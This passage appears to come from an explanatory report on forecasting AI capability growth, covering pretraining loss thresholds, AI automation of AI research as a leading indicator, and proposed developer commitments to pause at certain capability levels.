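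Construction and chip orders give the most warning, but they only help to forecast compute. Loss can show an improvement in pretraining before developers have finished turning the model into a product. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when its loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the 2026 pace, or roughly three years at the earlier pace. No reliable formula converts loss into time horizons, so this evidence is better used to change the weights in the forecast than to calculate a new growth rate.

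Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of a sudden acceleration. They suggest reassessing longer forecasts if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. With horizons of about a working week in November 2026, the second threshold may be only a doubling or two away. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if progress is this fast. The table's range of 11% to 32% comes from two published estimates of how much extra labour speeds up research, and better data on automation alone wouldn't narrow it.

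Agreed limits could cause the most abrupt break. OpenAI proposes that developers commit to not passing certain levels, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lucas's argument applies to the choice of measurement, because a limit based on pretraining loss alone would give companies a reason to put more effort into reasoning, which doesn't lower that loss. The limit would then change the relationship between loss and capability, and a forecaster who relied on the past relationship would underestimate models developed under the limit.
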